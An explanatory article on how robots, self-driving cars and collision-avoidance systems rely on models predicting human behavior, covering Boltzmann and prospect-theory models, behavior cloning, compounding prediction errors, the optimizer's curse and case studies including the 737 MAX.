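# Human Behavior Models in AI Planning: What Happens When Safety Depends on Predicting People

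## What is a human behavior model, and when does safety depend on it?

A human behavior model is a rule, formula or trained network that gives the probability of each action a person may take in a given situation. Robots, self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and software agents use such models to choose their own actions, because the results often depend on what a person does next. For example, a delivery robot in a corridor has to predict which side a walker will pass on, and a car at a junction whether the driver on the left will stop.

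Some of these models are very simple. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of models, the simplest of which assumes that people will keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. A more complex model assumes that people pursue their goals optimally but ignore the robot, and a still more complex one accounts for how the robot's movements change what people do. The more complex models take longer to compute, and a moving car has little time.

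A machine that kept clear of people wouldn't need to predict their behavior, but it would get little done. Dragan (2017) points out in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that cars that treat people as obstacles to avoid may never merge onto a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop. Engineers therefore build machines that predict what people will do, and the machines' safety then depends partly on those predictions.

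### How a planner uses the prediction

The planner is the part of the system that compares possible courses of action and picks one. It works from a state, a description of the situation at one moment. For a car, this is roughly the positions and speeds of everything nearby. An action is something the car or the person can do next, such as braking or turning. The designers assign a number, the reward, to what happens, so that a short delay and a collision can be compared on one scale. The horizon is how far ahead the planner looks, and it adds up the rewards over all the steps within the horizon. A policy is a rule for how an agent or a person acts in each state, and a behavior model is in effect an estimate of somebody's policy.

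The standard rule for choosing is to maximize the expected result. As Kochenderfer (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a textbook, sets it out, the planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. People enter through the probabilities. Write s for the current state, a for an action open to the machine and h for an action open to the person. Then

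expected value of a = Σ P(h | s) × V(s, a, h)

The sum runs over everything the person might do. P(h | s) is the behavior model's probability that the person does h in state s, and V(s, a, h) is the expected total reward if the machine does a and the person does h. If the person reacts to the machine, P(h | s) becomes P(h | s, a). The calculation doesn't test whether P is right, so the planner chooses the best action for the behavior the model predicts, even if the real person behaves differently.

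To predict several steps ahead, the model gives probabilities for the person's next step, then does the same from each state that step could lead to. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a small quadcopter sharing a room with a person on foot. The person walked at about 1 meter per second, while the drone flew at no more than 0.25 meters per second in each direction, too slow to dodge reliably at the last moment. The model assumed that the person was heading for a known spot and gave more direct steps a higher probability. The planner then searched for the most efficient route to the drone's goal on which the predicted chance of a collision was at most 1%.

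That 1% is a probability according to the model, and Fisac and colleagues state that any safety guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model behind it. In one of their scenarios, the person steps around a coffee spill that the drone has no information about. A model that assigns high probability to the direct route gives that detour very little, so the planner may send the drone into the person's path.

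### The yielding example

Suppose a self-driving car and another car reach a junction at about the same time. Going first gains the self-driving car 1 unit by avoiding a delay, a collision loses it 10,000 units, and waiting scores 0. For simplicity, assume the cars collide whenever the self-driving car goes and the other driver fails to yield. If p is the probability that the other driver fails to yield, going first is worth 1 − 10,000p, so it is better than waiting only when p is below 1 in 10,000.

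Now let the behavior model put p at 0.005% when the truth is 0.05%.

| | Chance the other driver fails to yield | Gain from going | Expected loss from going | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the model | 0.005% | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Break-even | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In reality | 0.05% | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The car goes, and loses 4 units on average each time. The planner's arithmetic is correct, and the rewards are what a sensible owner would have chosen. People would say that drivers "almost always yield" whether they yield 99.995% or 99.95% of the time. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not separate the two either, because there is about a 61% chance that drivers of the worse kind would yield every time. These numbers are invented, but real self-driving cars have hit vehicles that they had predicted would yield.

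A much bigger error can be harmless. If the model had predicted 1% when the truth was 5%, the car would have waited either way. The importance of an error depends on whether it changes the planner's action and how much harm the wrong action does. Safety depends heavily on a behavior model when a plausible error would change that action and could cause a crash.

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, make much the same argument for robots in general, that a model needs to be most accurate about the aspects of behavior that most affect the outcome. A robot that hands people dishes needs to model their arms. One that helps someone make tea doesn't, but it does need a good model of how quickly people understand its movements. For a car following another car, they doubt that anyone has to model exactly how drivers divide their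 visual attention. But the model does have to include the occasional late reaction or excessive braking, because a self-driving car that plans only for typical behavior from the car in front will not be defensive enough.

A more realistic model of human behavior does not automatically make a system safer. Kochenderfer describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose developers tried a more complex model of how pilots respond to its instructions. They found that it brought little benefit and made the planning problem significantly larger. But Markkula and Dogar concede that nobody knows in advance which aspects of human behavior matter in a complicated setting such as merging traffic. Training a network on human data is not enough by itself to identify them. The network's average accuracy is not much of a guide either, since most of the data comes from moments when nothing was at stake.

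### Predicting what people do and inferring what they want

Much AI safety research studies what people want, rather than what they will do, so that machines can pursue the right goals. A machine with the wrong goal can do harm even if it predicts people well. In the yielding example, the car has the right goal but crashes because its prediction is wrong, and better knowledge of what its owner wants would not have helped.

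The two problems also differ in what counts as evidence. A prediction that another driver will yield can be checked almost at once. But rare failures take a great many trials to measure, and if the car waits, no one learns whether the other driver would have yielded. Someone could in principle collect that missing evidence, whereas even a complete record of behavior would not be enough to establish what people want.

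Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that being able to predict everything a person does is not enough to determine what the person wants. Suppose an observer knows a person's policy perfectly and tries to split it into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a decision procedure, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. There is no unique way to split it, because any reward function fits the policy when paired with a decision procedure that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

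A driver who always stops at a yellow light might want to avoid risk and choose well. The driver might instead want to get through the junction but reliably pick the worst way to do it, or might have no preference and stop out of habit. All three explanations fit everything the driver has done and will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't determine what a person wants just by choosing the simplest account that fits the person's behavior, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the account. Absurd accounts, such as one in which people want nothing or want whatever they do, are among the simplest. A sensible account is also about as simple as its opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and always chooses what serves those wants worst. Both results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture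 that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, which they support with informal arguments. The two results are enough to show that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

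The ambiguity is harmless in itself for a planner that only needs to know what the person will do, because the absurd accounts of what the person wants predict exactly as well as the sensible one. Many planners, though, use wants to predict actions. The quadcopter's model starts from a destination and derives the walk, and Dragan describes a self-driving car whose model of other drivers used a reward function learned from human driving. This approach is attractive because a goal tends to carry over to new situations better than a record of past actions. Such a model should still be checked by whether the predicted actions occur. Its predictions can be correct even if its account of what people want is doubtful, and a reasonable account doesn't guarantee correct predictions.

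### Where the model sits

The drone and the car at the junction both use a behavior model while they are moving. A model can also be an assumption that designers make before the machine exists, or be built into the simulated people they use to train and test it. Where the model is located determines who can notice its errors.

Kochenderfer's collision-avoidance system, an early version of ACAS X, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planner uses a model of how pilots respond. After a first instruction, the pilot has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to comply, which makes the average delay 5 seconds, and then keeps complying for as long as that instruction lasts. In this model, about one pilot in six has still not started after ten seconds. The planner's rewards include −1 for a near collision and −0.008 for reversing an instruction from "climb"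 to "descend" or back. Considering only these two rewards, a reversal is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.8 percentage points, which depends on how fast pilots really respond. In flight, the system uses the aircraft's vertical speed to update its estimate of whether the pilot is complying.

A recent example, *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), adds people's awareness of danger to the predictions that a robot plans with. When the model is inside the planner, an error in the model shows up as a gap between predicted and observed movement while the machine is running, so there is some chance of catching it in time.

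A human behavior model can be a written assumption in a safety assessment. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would readily recognize the problem and act immediately to counter it. Partly for that reason, it rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it, so they omitted the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

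In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on those flights, and on an earlier one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing's assumption that the pilot would act immediately is also a behavior model, a crude one that gives a single action a probability close to 1. Boeing had tested it with fewer cockpit alerts than the crews faced, and the aircraft had no way to revise it during flight.

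AI agents often practice with simulated people when practicing with real ones would be slow or dangerous. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a two-player cooking game and recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a separate network on each part to copy the players, a method called behavior cloning. One network became the agent's training partner. The training treated this partner's moves as part of the game's environment, so the agent learned to work with them much as it learned the layout of the kitchen. The other network was a "human proxy" that stood in for real people in the tests. The copies were far from perfect. Some got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers added a rule that freed them with a random move.

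Carroll and colleagues also tested their agents with real people, but human proxies remain in use. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares versions of its training method by how well the resulting agents play with a human proxy. Markkula and Dogar report that simulated road users are increasingly important in testing automated vehicles. Such tests can miss an error in the agent's model of people because the simulated people can share that error. If the simulated drivers always yield, a car that leaves no room for a driver who does not yield will still get a perfect score. Using separate networks for training and testing, as Carroll and colleagues did, guards against an agent that has only learned the quirks of one network, but it does not help when a human habit is missing from all of the recordings.

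## What do planners assume about how people choose?

Designers get the probabilities a planner needs in two main ways. They can assume a rule for how people choose and calculate the probabilities from it, or they can record people and train a network to copy them.

The simplest rule is that people always take the action that is best for them. The designers write a reward function for the person, which might reward reaching a destination quickly without a collision. The planner calculates which action has the highest reward and predicts with certainty that the person will take it. In the yielding example, if yielding is better for the other driver, the model assigns zero probability to that driver not yielding, so the self-driving car always goes.

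### The Boltzmann model

The usual repair is to keep the reward function and add noise. In the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational model, people choose better actions more often but not always:

P(action) = exp(beta × value of the action) / Σ exp(beta × value of each possible action)

The probability is proportional to exp(beta × value), and the division only makes the probabilities add up to 1. When beta, the rationality coefficient, is zero, every action is equally likely. As beta grows, the model approaches a perfectly rational person. An action worth d more than another is exp(beta × d) times as likely, so only differences in value affect the probabilities.

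Suppose the other driver at the junction values yielding 1 unit more than not yielding. The self-driving car still gains 1 unit by going first and loses 10,000 in a collision.

| Beta | Chance the other driver fails to yield | Car's expected result from going | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | −2,688 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.0123% | −0.23 | Wait |
| 10 | 0.0045% | +0.55 | Go |

The car acts differently with a beta of 9 than with a beta of 10, but telling the two values apart would take tens of thousands of encounters. If engineers fit beta to ordinary driving, the estimated probability of the rare dangerous action comes mostly from the shape of the formula, not from observations of that action.

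*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom of choice in psychology, under which the chance of picking an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Roboticists extended it from single options to whole paths. The formula is popular partly because it needs only a reward function and one number. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) notes that planners have used it to help people reach a goal the machine did not know in advance, using only data observed during the task. The drone that shared a room with a walker also used this kind of model.

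A single beta describes a person only crudely. Some planners re-estimate it while they run. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets it vary with the situation, so a model can represent the same person as reliable in one situation and erratic in another. But the model has other problems that no choice of beta fixes.

### Counting similar options twice

The Boltzmann model treats every option as separate, even when two are nearly the same. Suppose a walker can pass a table on the left or the right and both routes are equally good. The model predicts a 50% chance that the walker goes left. If the software adds a second left-hand route a few centimeters from the first, there are three equally good options, and the predicted chance of going left rises to 67% even though nothing about the walker has changed.

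Bobu and colleagues tested the Boltzmann model with 80 people online. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and an equally short route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another group saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right, both similar to the original right-hand route. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left should drop to 23%, but 41% went left. The researchers' own model, LESS, gives a route less weight the more similar routes there are around it, and it predicted no drop. The second group had only 37 people, and its result was statistically compatible with LESS but not with the Boltzmann model.

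The problem is probably worse for real movement than for this choice between a few lines on a screen. A person's possible paths form a continuum, so the software usually has to work with a sample of them. How many sampled paths fall on each side depends on the sampling method and the shape of the room. Bobu and colleagues point out that a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few similar paths near it. The Boltzmann model will therefore tend to underestimate how often people take the gap, and a robot that stops in the gap will be in the way more often than its planner predicted.

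One difficulty with LESS is that designers have to decide what makes two paths similar. Its test results were also mixed. When 12 people guided a robot arm to show how it should carry a mug, LESS gave steadier estimates of what one person wanted than the Boltzmann model did in two of the three tasks. But the Boltzmann estimates were steadier when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations.

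### Reasoning about each other

The best action for a person often depends on what the machine will do, which depends on what the person will do. Level-k models end this loop after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 person follows a simple rule and ignores everyone else. A level-1 person does whatever is best if everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 person does whatever is best if everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

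When two cars approach a merge, each driver would like to go first, but a crash is far worse than a delay. A level-0 driver keeps going. A level-1 driver expects the other car to keep going and brakes. A level-2 driver expects the other car to brake and keeps going, and a level-3 driver expects that and brakes. In situations like this, a planner that is wrong by one level about the other driver predicts the opposite of what happens. Noise in the model makes its predictions less certain but doesn't identify the right level.

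Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), mention stopping at one or two levels of reasoning as one way to avoid an endless regress. Their own structured model avoids it by assuming that the person already knows the robot's plan and responds optimally. They call this a very strong assumption because it amounts to the person reading the robot's mind.

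### Choices that involve risk

The models described so far assume that people value an uncertain result by its average, but people often don't. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

Changing beta cannot fix this. The exponential rises with value, so the action with the better average always gets at least as much probability as the worse one. According to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work, no setting of beta makes a suboptimal action the most likely one. If most people choose the worse action, a Boltzmann model fits best with beta at zero, where it gives both actions equal probability.

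Kwon and colleagues replaced the true averages in the Boltzmann formula with values calculated using cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioral economics. The perceived value of a gain R is R raised to a power between 0 and 1, so large gains count for less than their full size, and a separate factor can make losses weigh more than gains. The model also distorts probabilities, typically raising small ones and lowering large ones.

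One of their tasks was stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower was quicker to build and earned 105 points, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts that at least half of people will choose the unstable tower. But if people perceive a gain as its square root, the stable tower is worth about 4.5 to them and the unstable one about 0.2 × 10.2, or 2.0, so they would strongly prefer the stable tower. Exaggerating the 20% chance of success makes the unstable tower more attractive, so prospect theory can fit either choice. To make a prediction, it needs parameters estimated from people who faced a similar choice.

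Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey about the towers preferred the stable one, and the lab's summary reports 84% for its preliminary studies. Ten people then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the Boltzmann model, it reached for the cup that suited the unstable tower and often got in the person's way. With the prospect-theory model, the teams finished sooner and the arm traveled a shorter distance. This is good evidence that the Boltzmann model's error hurts teamwork in practice. It is weaker evidence for prospect theory specifically, because a robot that just counted which tower people usually build would probably have done as well.

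In the other task, a survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a late fee. The researchers varied the chance that the light would turn red, how much people knew about that chance, and whether they had 8 seconds or unlimited time to answer. When the chance of red was 95%, stopping was the better choice on average, most people stopped, and the two models fitted equally well. When it was 5%, driving on was better on average, but most people still stopped, and only the prospect-theory model could account for this. In questions where one option was clearly better, people picked it 93% of the time, so the error seems to matter most when neither option is clearly better.

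Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same survey answers they had used to fit them, which favors the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that this model could overfit when data is scarce. The planner also has to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. Nobody in the survey risked a real fine, which matters for safety because a car waiting to turn left that had learned from these answers would predict that oncoming drivers stop, and would be readier to turn in front of them. Kwon and colleagues open their paper with the danger of a driver who speeds up to beat the light.

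### Mistakes that people repeat

The Boltzmann model assumes that a person's earlier choices don't affect the next one, once the current situation is known. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the model already includes the person's preference for a short walk, it still predicts B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. But people have habits and fixed misconceptions, so they tend to repeat their mistakes.

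Laidlaw and Dragan solve this by applying the formula to whole policies, so that a policy's probability is proportional to exp(beta × its expected total reward). Each action the planner observes then shifts probability toward the policies that fit it. Suppose, for simplicity, there are only two kinds of walker. One takes route A on 90% of days, and the other takes route B on 90% of days. The model starts by giving them probabilities of 27% and 73%, so it predicts a 32% chance of A on the first day. After four days of A, the walker is almost certainly the first kind, and the predicted chance of A on the fifth day is 90%.

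A real game has too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes in the state of the game and a list of 1,000 random numbers, so that each list produces a different policy. The training favored policies that scored well and differed from one another. They then had 50,000 of these simulated players play the game and, still without human data, trained a second network to predict a player's next move from the moves so far.

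They tested the new model on recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens of the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues built. Neither the perfectly rational model nor the Boltzmann model did better than random guessing in any of the three. The new model did almost as well as a network trained on human recordings, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

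Two details make the result a little less damning for the Boltzmann model. Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit beta to the recordings, but used the noisiest setting at which the simulated players still scored reasonably. Most of the recorded actions were also "stay", meaning the player briefly did nothing. When the researchers left those actions out, the Boltzmann model beat random guessing but remained behind the other two. Leaving them out also showed that a version of their method with no information about the game's rewards had looked about as good as the network trained on recordings mainly because it kept predicting "stay".

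Agents trained to cooperate with the new model also did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, though they were tested with a human proxy rather than a person. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that could not, so it isn't clear that adapting to a partner's habits, the method's main attraction, helped with cooperation. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are just hard to train.

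Engineers also use these models to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and the same errors can do more damage there. When a planner uses a model to predict behavior, an error in a probability changes the expected value of an action by at most the size of the error times what is at stake. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that inference has no such limit. When actions vary continuously, one can construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward function is still badly wrong. The example is contrived, since it alters the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer recorded. Under an assumption that rules out such cases, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and data from 10 people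 playing a moon-landing game were consistent with this more hopeful result. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger effects with simulated people who had a systematic bias, such as short-sightedness. Treating them as noisily rational could give a worse estimate of what they wanted than ignoring their behavior altogether. Assuming the right kind of bias often gave a much better estimate, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

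### Copying recorded behavior

Behavior cloning, which Carroll and colleagues used to copy their players, makes no assumption about what people want. The network can pick up habits that nobody thought to write into a formula, and it was the standard that Laidlaw and Dragan's model had to match. (Language models that play the part of a person extend the idea to human text.)

To train a network to predict people, someone has to record them in the setting where the machine will work, clean the recordings and often choose the network's input features. A network trained in one setting may not work in another.

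Situations that nobody recorded are a harder problem. To predict many steps ahead, a planner feeds the network's predictions back into it. A small mistake puts the simulated person in a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next mistake is more likely. Choudhury and colleagues cite a result that if a network errs on a fraction ε of single steps, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T², compared with ε × T if the mistakes were independent. Doubling the horizon can therefore quadruple the error. The planner adds to the problem by searching for the action with the best predicted result. That action may be a maneuver that no one in the recordings had to react to, so the data doesn't show how people would respond.

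### When a wrong assumption beats a good copy

Choudhury and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated road, where a robot car starts behind another car and tries to pass it while leaving its lane as little as possible. The best tactic is to get the other driver to make room. The structured model assumes that this driver is maximizing a reward based on known features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and learns from recordings only how much weight to give each one. The researchers compared it with a network trained on the same recordings and a network that they kept retraining on the robot's own encounters. All the drivers were simulated, so the researchers could control exactly how wrong the assumptions were.

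When the assumptions were right, the structured model did best and needed the least data. The network trained only on recordings never learned to pass. The retrained network came close to the structured model but needed about a hundred times as much data.

The researchers then changed the driver in seven ways. The structured model kept its lead in four of them, including a driver with blind spots and a driver who could not brake or turn as sharply. The blind-spot case was a weak test because the robot was hardly ever in the blind spot while passing. The retrained network outperformed the structured model after 900 samples when the driver's sensitivity to nearby cars depended on direction, and after 500 when the driver planned only one step ahead. The gap was largest with a driver who panicked and stopped whenever a car came within two car lengths behind. The network learned to change lanes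 and pass smoothly, while the structured model barely got around the stopped car.

But the retrained network has to practice on people while its predictions are still poor. After about 250 samples with the short-sighted driver, the car using the structured model had settled on a clean lane change, while the car using the network was still hitting the other car. The researchers also took models trained with the original driver and tested them on the changed drivers without retraining. The structured model did better every time, even with the driver who panicked. The network's advantage with that driver depended on practice with drivers who panic.

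## How much harm can a small prediction error do?

In the yielding example, an error of 0.045 percentage points in one prediction was enough to make the car take a risk that wasn't worth taking. Real planners predict dozens of steps ahead and compare many plans, and both can turn a small error into a large one.

### How errors add up over time

Total variation distance is a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible action. It is also the model's largest error in the probability of any action or group of actions. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability to a pedestrian walking on and 0.1% to the pedestrian stopping, while the true probabilities are 99.8% and 0.2%, the distance is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

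Now suppose the distance is at most ε (epsilon) at every step, whatever has happened so far. Imagine a modeled pedestrian and a real one who start in the same situation, with the machine following the same plan in both cases. One can pair up their random choices so that they do the same thing with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. The chance that they have done something different at least once in T steps is then at most T × ε. If they never have, the modeled walk ends in a collision exactly when the real one does. So

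true chance of a collision ≤ computed chance + T × ε

If ε is 0.001 and the plan has 50 steps, or five seconds at a tenth of a second per step, the last term is 5%. A plan that passes a 1% risk limit, like the one the quadcopter's planner used, may then have a true risk of 6%.

A small prediction error does the most harm when the model gives zero probability to an action that the real person takes once in 1,000 steps, such as lunging into the machine's path, and the action always causes a collision. An error of the same size about whether the person waves does no harm. Testing can't easily rule out the harmful kind of error. To be 95% confident that an action happens less than once in 1,000 steps, an engineer has to watch about 3,000 independent steps without seeing it.

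A collision either happens or doesn't, so the bound on its probability grows in proportion to T. The error in total reward can grow faster, because an early mistake can affect every later step. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1. By step t, the modeled and real courses have diverged with probability at most t × ε, so the expected reward at that step is off by at most t × ε. Summing over all steps gives ε × T(T + 1)/2, or roughly half of ε × T². With ε at 0.001, the error is at most about 1.3 points out of 50 over 50 steps, and about 5 out of 100 over 100 steps.

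The loss from choosing the wrong plan can be twice as large as the error in evaluating a single plan, since the planner may overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) derives bounds of this kind for a robot working with a person. To keep the loss fixed, the permitted model error must shrink with the square of the planning horizon, and choosing a plan permits half as much error as evaluating one. The harm from an early surprise depends on the task. In a strictly competitive game, an opponent's blunder can only help a machine that planned for a perfect opponent, but in a joint task, a partner's blunder can ruin the plan.

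In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the T² result that Choudhury and colleagues cite for behavior cloning, in which a network acts in place of the person it copied. The result assumes that the network errs with probability ε on average in the situations that the person got into. This is weaker than the assumption above because nothing limits the network's errors in other situations. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the extra cost is at most ε × T².

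*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes a case where mistakes grow quadratically with the length of the sequence. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and it is wrong once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item. When it is given its own previous output instead, the paper's formula gives an average of 1.2 mistakes over 50 steps, compared with 0.05 if the mistakes were independent.

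The extra cost grows more slowly when the system can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if one mistake adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost over T steps is at most u × T × ε, provided the error rate ε is measured in the situations that the network itself gets into. A system can usually recover from drifting a few centimeters off a line, but not from a collision.

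This analysis works best when there are only a few distinct actions. People's speed and direction vary continuously, so a model that is always wrong by a centimeter per second never predicts exactly the right action. If the person moves perfectly predictably, the model's total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound is useless. Researchers instead measure such errors by how far the predicted action is from the real one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a copying network's errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that look benign, although sufficiently varied recordings prevent this. With distinct actions, errors can grow more slowly than T². According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the error measure used in training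 can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon.

### Choosing the plan that looks safest

The bound on collisions applies to a plan fixed in advance. But a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, and the model often underestimates that plan's risk.

Suppose a planner chooses the plan with the lowest estimated risk from 20 plans, each with a true risk of 2%. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of 20 such estimates is on average about 1.87 standard deviations too low, so the chosen plan appears to have a risk of about 1.1%.

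| Plans compared | Average apparent risk of the chosen plan | Chance that at least one plan passes a 1% limit | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 37% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 99% | 2% |

A 1% limit would almost always reject any one of these plans, but with 20 to choose from, at least one passes more than a third of the time. The more plans the AI considers, the more likely it is that one will pass.

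Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The example is close to the worst case because all the plans are equally risky. As Smith and Winkler (2007) note in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart. If stopping is far safer than every other plan, it will usually look safest too. Real plans also share errors. If the model overestimates every driver's willingness to yield by the same amount, comparing more plans neither adds to that error nor removes it.

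Recent robot experiments support the general point, though they did not involve predicting people. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner searched for actions that a network trained on preference labels would score highly. In a drawer-opening task with synthetic labels, searching harder sharply raised the network's score for what the robot did but made the true result worse. With labels from people, the score fell instead. The paper attributes this to plans that looked good when chosen but did not hold up once the planner re-planned. In a window-opening task, searching harder helped. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested was too optimistic about the plans it carried out. The planner with the more powerful search was no worse than the others, and some of the optimism came from how the researchers trained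 the value estimates. So planners can overrate the plans they choose, but I would not assume that a better optimizer always makes this worse.

### When acting on a prediction changes behavior

So far ε has been a fixed number that engineers could in principle measure. But acting on a prediction changes what people do, so an earlier measurement of ε may no longer apply.

Suppose engineers record drivers at junctions while a cautious self-driving car waits for large gaps, then train a model that predicts these drivers very well. A new version of the car relies on the model and pulls out into smaller gaps, so other drivers now face situations that hardly occur in the recordings. Some who yielded to the cautious car may not yield to this one. People may also adapt over time, for example by stepping into the road more readily once they learn that the car always stops. Retraining on new recordings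 corrects the model for the car's current behavior, but the corrected model changes that behavior again. A guarantee based on past error rates can fail for the same reason, because those rates were measured before the car's behavior changed.

A self-driving car's predictions affect the path it takes, which can change how others on the road move. Tests on recorded driving miss this effect because the car's path is already fixed. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting mismatch between recorded tests and real driving the dynamics gap.

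### Prediction scores and driving performance

Public benchmarks mostly rank predictors by displacement error, the distance between predicted and actual positions. Tran and colleagues tested whether a good score leads to good driving. Using recordings from a traffic simulator, they scored eight predictors, from a rule that everyone keeps a constant velocity to neural networks that use the road map. They then used each predictor with two planners to drive a car in that simulator along 50-meter routes among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, in 50 scenarios per planner. The driving score combined safety, speed and smoothness. Safety meant staying at least a meter from everyone, because one of the planners rarely caused a collision.

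Average error on the recordings had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner, but error measured during the drives correlated with it much more strongly. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with one planner, and 70% with the other, to the dynamics gap. These figures come from changes in correlation coefficients across only eight predictors, and the shares for all the causes they examined add up to more than 100%, so the exact shares are less reliable than the finding that the dynamics gap matters most. Computing time also mattered. When the more sophisticated planner had to work in real time, the two simplest predictors led to the best driving, because slower ones left it too little time to plan.

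Even without feedback, a model's average error over a dataset can understate its error where prediction matters most. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) replayed 50 recorded scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. The other road users could not react to the car. For five of the six neural networks tested, the error was about 50% larger during these drives than over the whole dataset.

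Bouzidi and colleagues tested a prediction network and a version of it with 86% fewer parameters and a slightly larger error on the standard test. With a planner that prepares for several possible futures, the small version collided in 1 scene and the full one in 4. With a planner that considers only the most likely future, the small version had 8 collisions and the full one had 6. These counts are too small to rank the networks, but the difference between planners is clearer. Across all the predictors, the single-future planner collided in 5 to 9 scenes and the multi-future planner in 1 to 4. The single-future planner collided in 6 scenes even when the researchers gave it everyone's exact future movements.

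The best evidence that average prediction accuracy matters comes from the self-driving company Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes networks of the same design but different sizes, trained on 5.6 million miles of human driving and then adapted to drive a simulated car. With more training compute, both prediction error and the number of failed drives fell. According to the paper, earlier studies found no such link because they compared networks that differed in many other ways. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern with more training data, including fewer collisions, although the gains from copying human drivers leveled off after about 20,000 scenes.

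I find Waymo's explanation plausible. Better prediction within one design probably does improve driving, but a leaderboard that compares different designs is a weak guide to which is safer. Waymo's result is less directly about safety than it looks, because a drive also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures could therefore fall without an equal fall in collisions. The same network also did both the predicting and the driving, so the study did not test a predictor feeding a separate planner.

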